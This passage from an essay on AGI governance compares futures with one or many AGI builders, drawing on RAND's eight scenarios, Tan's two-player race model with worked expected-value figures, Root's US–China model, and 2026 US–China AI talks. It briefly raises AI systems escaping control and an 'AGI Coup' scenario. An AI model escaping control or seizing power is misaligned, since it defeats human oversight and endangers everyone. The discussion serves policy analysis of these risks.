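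If domination, once achieved, never ends, his prediction becomes more likely to come true over time, because a balance of power would have to survive every crisis. Suppose there is a 10% chance in each decade that one power takes over for good. The chance that this has happened is 65% after one century and 99.5% after five centuries.

This calculation assumes that the danger never fades. If the chance is 10% in the first decade and halves each decade after that, the total never exceeds about 19%. The chance might fall because owners learn to defend themselves or agree on better rules, or because they spread into space, where distance makes conquest difficult. Obedient subordinates also help a ruler keep what it has, but small countries could use them too and would become harder to overthrow from within. If Fearon is right, nuclear weapons would make a final war too destructive to be worth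 winning.

An alliance might form without a war. AIs that could accurately predict who would win a fight would have good reason to settle and avoid the damage. If they could also make the agreement unbreakable, the alliance would count as one dominant power by Tomasik's definition, even though several owners shared in it. The importance of building AGI first would then depend on how strong the first builder was when they negotiated.

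### RAND's eight futures

Pavel and colleagues compare futures in which several parties develop AGI at about the same time with futures in which one party leads. They interviewed 26 experts and wrote one scenario for each combination of leadership and outcome.

| Outcome | Several parties | One leading party |
|---|---|---|
| The United States gains power | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | The New '90s |
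| Its adversaries gain power | Cold War 2 | Authoritarian Advantage |
| Both lose power | The Wild Frontier | The AGI Coup |
| AGI development stops | The Corked Bottle | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

The scenarios in the table were chosen for their impact rather than their likelihood, and every cell was filled on purpose, so the table can't show whether AGI is safer with many owners or one. The assumptions behind each scenario are more useful.

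In the "coalition of democracies" scenario, AGI favours neither attack nor defence, and ordinary companies can use it to protect themselves. The United States and its allies share it and keep the necessary chips from their adversaries. In the "New '90s" scenario, AGI is much better at finding security holes than at fixing them, so the US government takes direct control of its development. The United States leads in both scenarios, but it can safely let AGI spread only if attack isn't much easier than defence.

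The cost of AGI explains much of the difference between the Cold War 2 and Wild Frontier scenarios. In Cold War 2, AGI remains expensive, and the United States and China end up with roughly equal systems and confront each other over Taiwan with automated ships and aircraft. In the Wild Frontier, AGI becomes cheap, so companies, criminals and political radicals get it too. Governments face sudden unemployment, cyberattacks and malfunctioning AIs at once, and they lose power to everyone else. Of the eight scenarios, the Wild Frontier is the closest to the opening scenario, and its many AGIs don't keep one another in check.

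The AGI Coup fits oddly in the column with one leading party, because it involves several companies racing to build the AIs and taking too little care as a result. A coup like this could just as well happen in a world with many owners.

### When racers hold back

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) uses a mathematical model of a two-player race to argue that even a very large danger might not make everyone slow down.

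A simplified version shows why. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to whoever deploys it first and nothing to the other player, and that deploying it carries a 10% chance of a catastrophe that costs each player 2,000. The first to deploy can expect

0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 2,000 = −110

This is a bad bet, and both players would be better off if nobody deployed, which is worth 0. But a player who waits while the other deploys can expect −200, which is worse than taking the bet. The expected damage of 200 is the same whoever goes first, so the choice depends only on the prize, and making the catastrophe ten times as bad would not change it. Tan calls the conditions under which rational players deploy despite an expected loss the "suicide region", and he finds that a worse catastrophe makes it larger.

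Tan contrasts his result with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which both players can stably hold back if the harm from a misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. Players in that model choose before the race begins, when each can still match the other's restraint, whereas Tan's players are already racing and each assumes the other will continue.

The example can cover both cases if it includes a probability *p* that everyone else holds back if one player does. Waiting then avoids 200 in expected damage with probability *p* and gives up a prize with an expected value of 90. Waiting is better if 200*p* > 90, which means *p* must be above 45%. The table extends this calculation to several rivals, each with an independent 95% chance of holding back, and to cases where coming second is worth something.

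| Value of coming second | Chance needed that all rivals hold back | Most rivals a player can have and still prefer to wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 15 |
| 50 | 29% | 24 |
| 90 | 7.6% | 50 |

Restraint is harder with more builders, because any one of them can break it. But it gets much easier if coming second is nearly as good as coming first. Governments and companies that believed this would have much less reason to rush, so the belief itself would make the race safer. Tan assumes instead that the second player gets almost nothing, which contradicts premise 4.

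Tan suggests two ways out. One is to make whoever deploys an unsafe AGI liable for the damage. In his model, the liability has to reach twice each player's loss from the catastrophe. He thinks the threat of liability would make developers more careful, even though nobody could collect after a disaster that killed everyone. The other is to have the winner share the prize. He doubts that smaller disasters would slow the race, since the prize would be just as tempting. Pavel and colleagues assume the opposite in their Corked Bottle scenario, where damage to critical infrastructure leads to a treaty that limits AGI, though the United States and China both cheat on it.

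*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China and finds that they sabotage each other, although both economies would grow fastest if they cooperated. The possibility of powerful new weapons or a surprise attack makes matters worse. Cooperation becomes possible when the model includes dangers that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse and the spread of AGI to others. So shared danger can lead countries to hold back, but only if doing so reduces the danger.

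### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks, according to *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the Trump administration held its first formal AI dialogue with China that September, while Trump was still rejecting guardrails in public.

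During Xi's state visit later that month, they announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a direct channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", instead of "AI". The White House said the dialogue would meet again by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026).

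On 19 November, at their third summit of the year, the US and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The US government later said both men believed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither side has explained how this would work.

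A direct channel could prevent some of the false alarms that worry MAIM's critics. If an American AI broke into a Chinese power company by accident, officials could explain before anyone retaliated. But none of these announcements limits what either country may build or lets inspectors check. They also involve only two governments, and the United States tightened its chip controls just before the Shenzhen meeting. In terms of the race example, the talks may have slightly raised each side's estimate of the chance that the other would hold back.

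### What the first builder could still decide

Even in a world with many AGIs, the first builder's safety choices would affect everyone. If its AGI escaped control, later builders might never get the chance to finish their own. If the AGI worked well, they would copy its design, run its weights or distil the model, and could pick up its flaws along with its abilities. A first builder that published reliable methods for controlling an AGI would save the others much work and leave them less excuse for neglecting safety.

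Competition limits how careful the first builder of AGI can be. If its closest competitor is three months behind and thorough testing takes a year, the competitor may well deploy first. A cautious first builder would therefore need a longer lead or an agreement that others would also wait.

The first builder could also set standards that last. Pavel and colleagues compare the coalition of democracies to the early internet, which the United States developed, shared with its allies first, and took the lead in governing. The builder of the first widely used AGI might settle how AIs identify themselves to one another, what records they keep, and which decisions they must refer to a person. Later builders could choose other rules, but they would have trouble doing business with anyone already using the first ones.

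Whether there is a balance of power could depend on how the first builder treats those that follow. In Mushroom Cloud Computing, the United States pulls ahead and keeps advanced chips from China. Chinese leaders fear they will fall behind permanently and may move against Taiwan, much as Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941 under pressure from American sanctions. Sharing the benefits of AGI would give a rival less reason to take such a risk, as in Tan's model, but only if the rival believed the sharing would continue.

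CNAS doubts that building AGI first would automatically bring dominance, because a country would still have to turn the technology into wealth and military strength. It still advises the US government to rehearse when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and to prepare to steal or reverse-engineer the technology if China gets it first.
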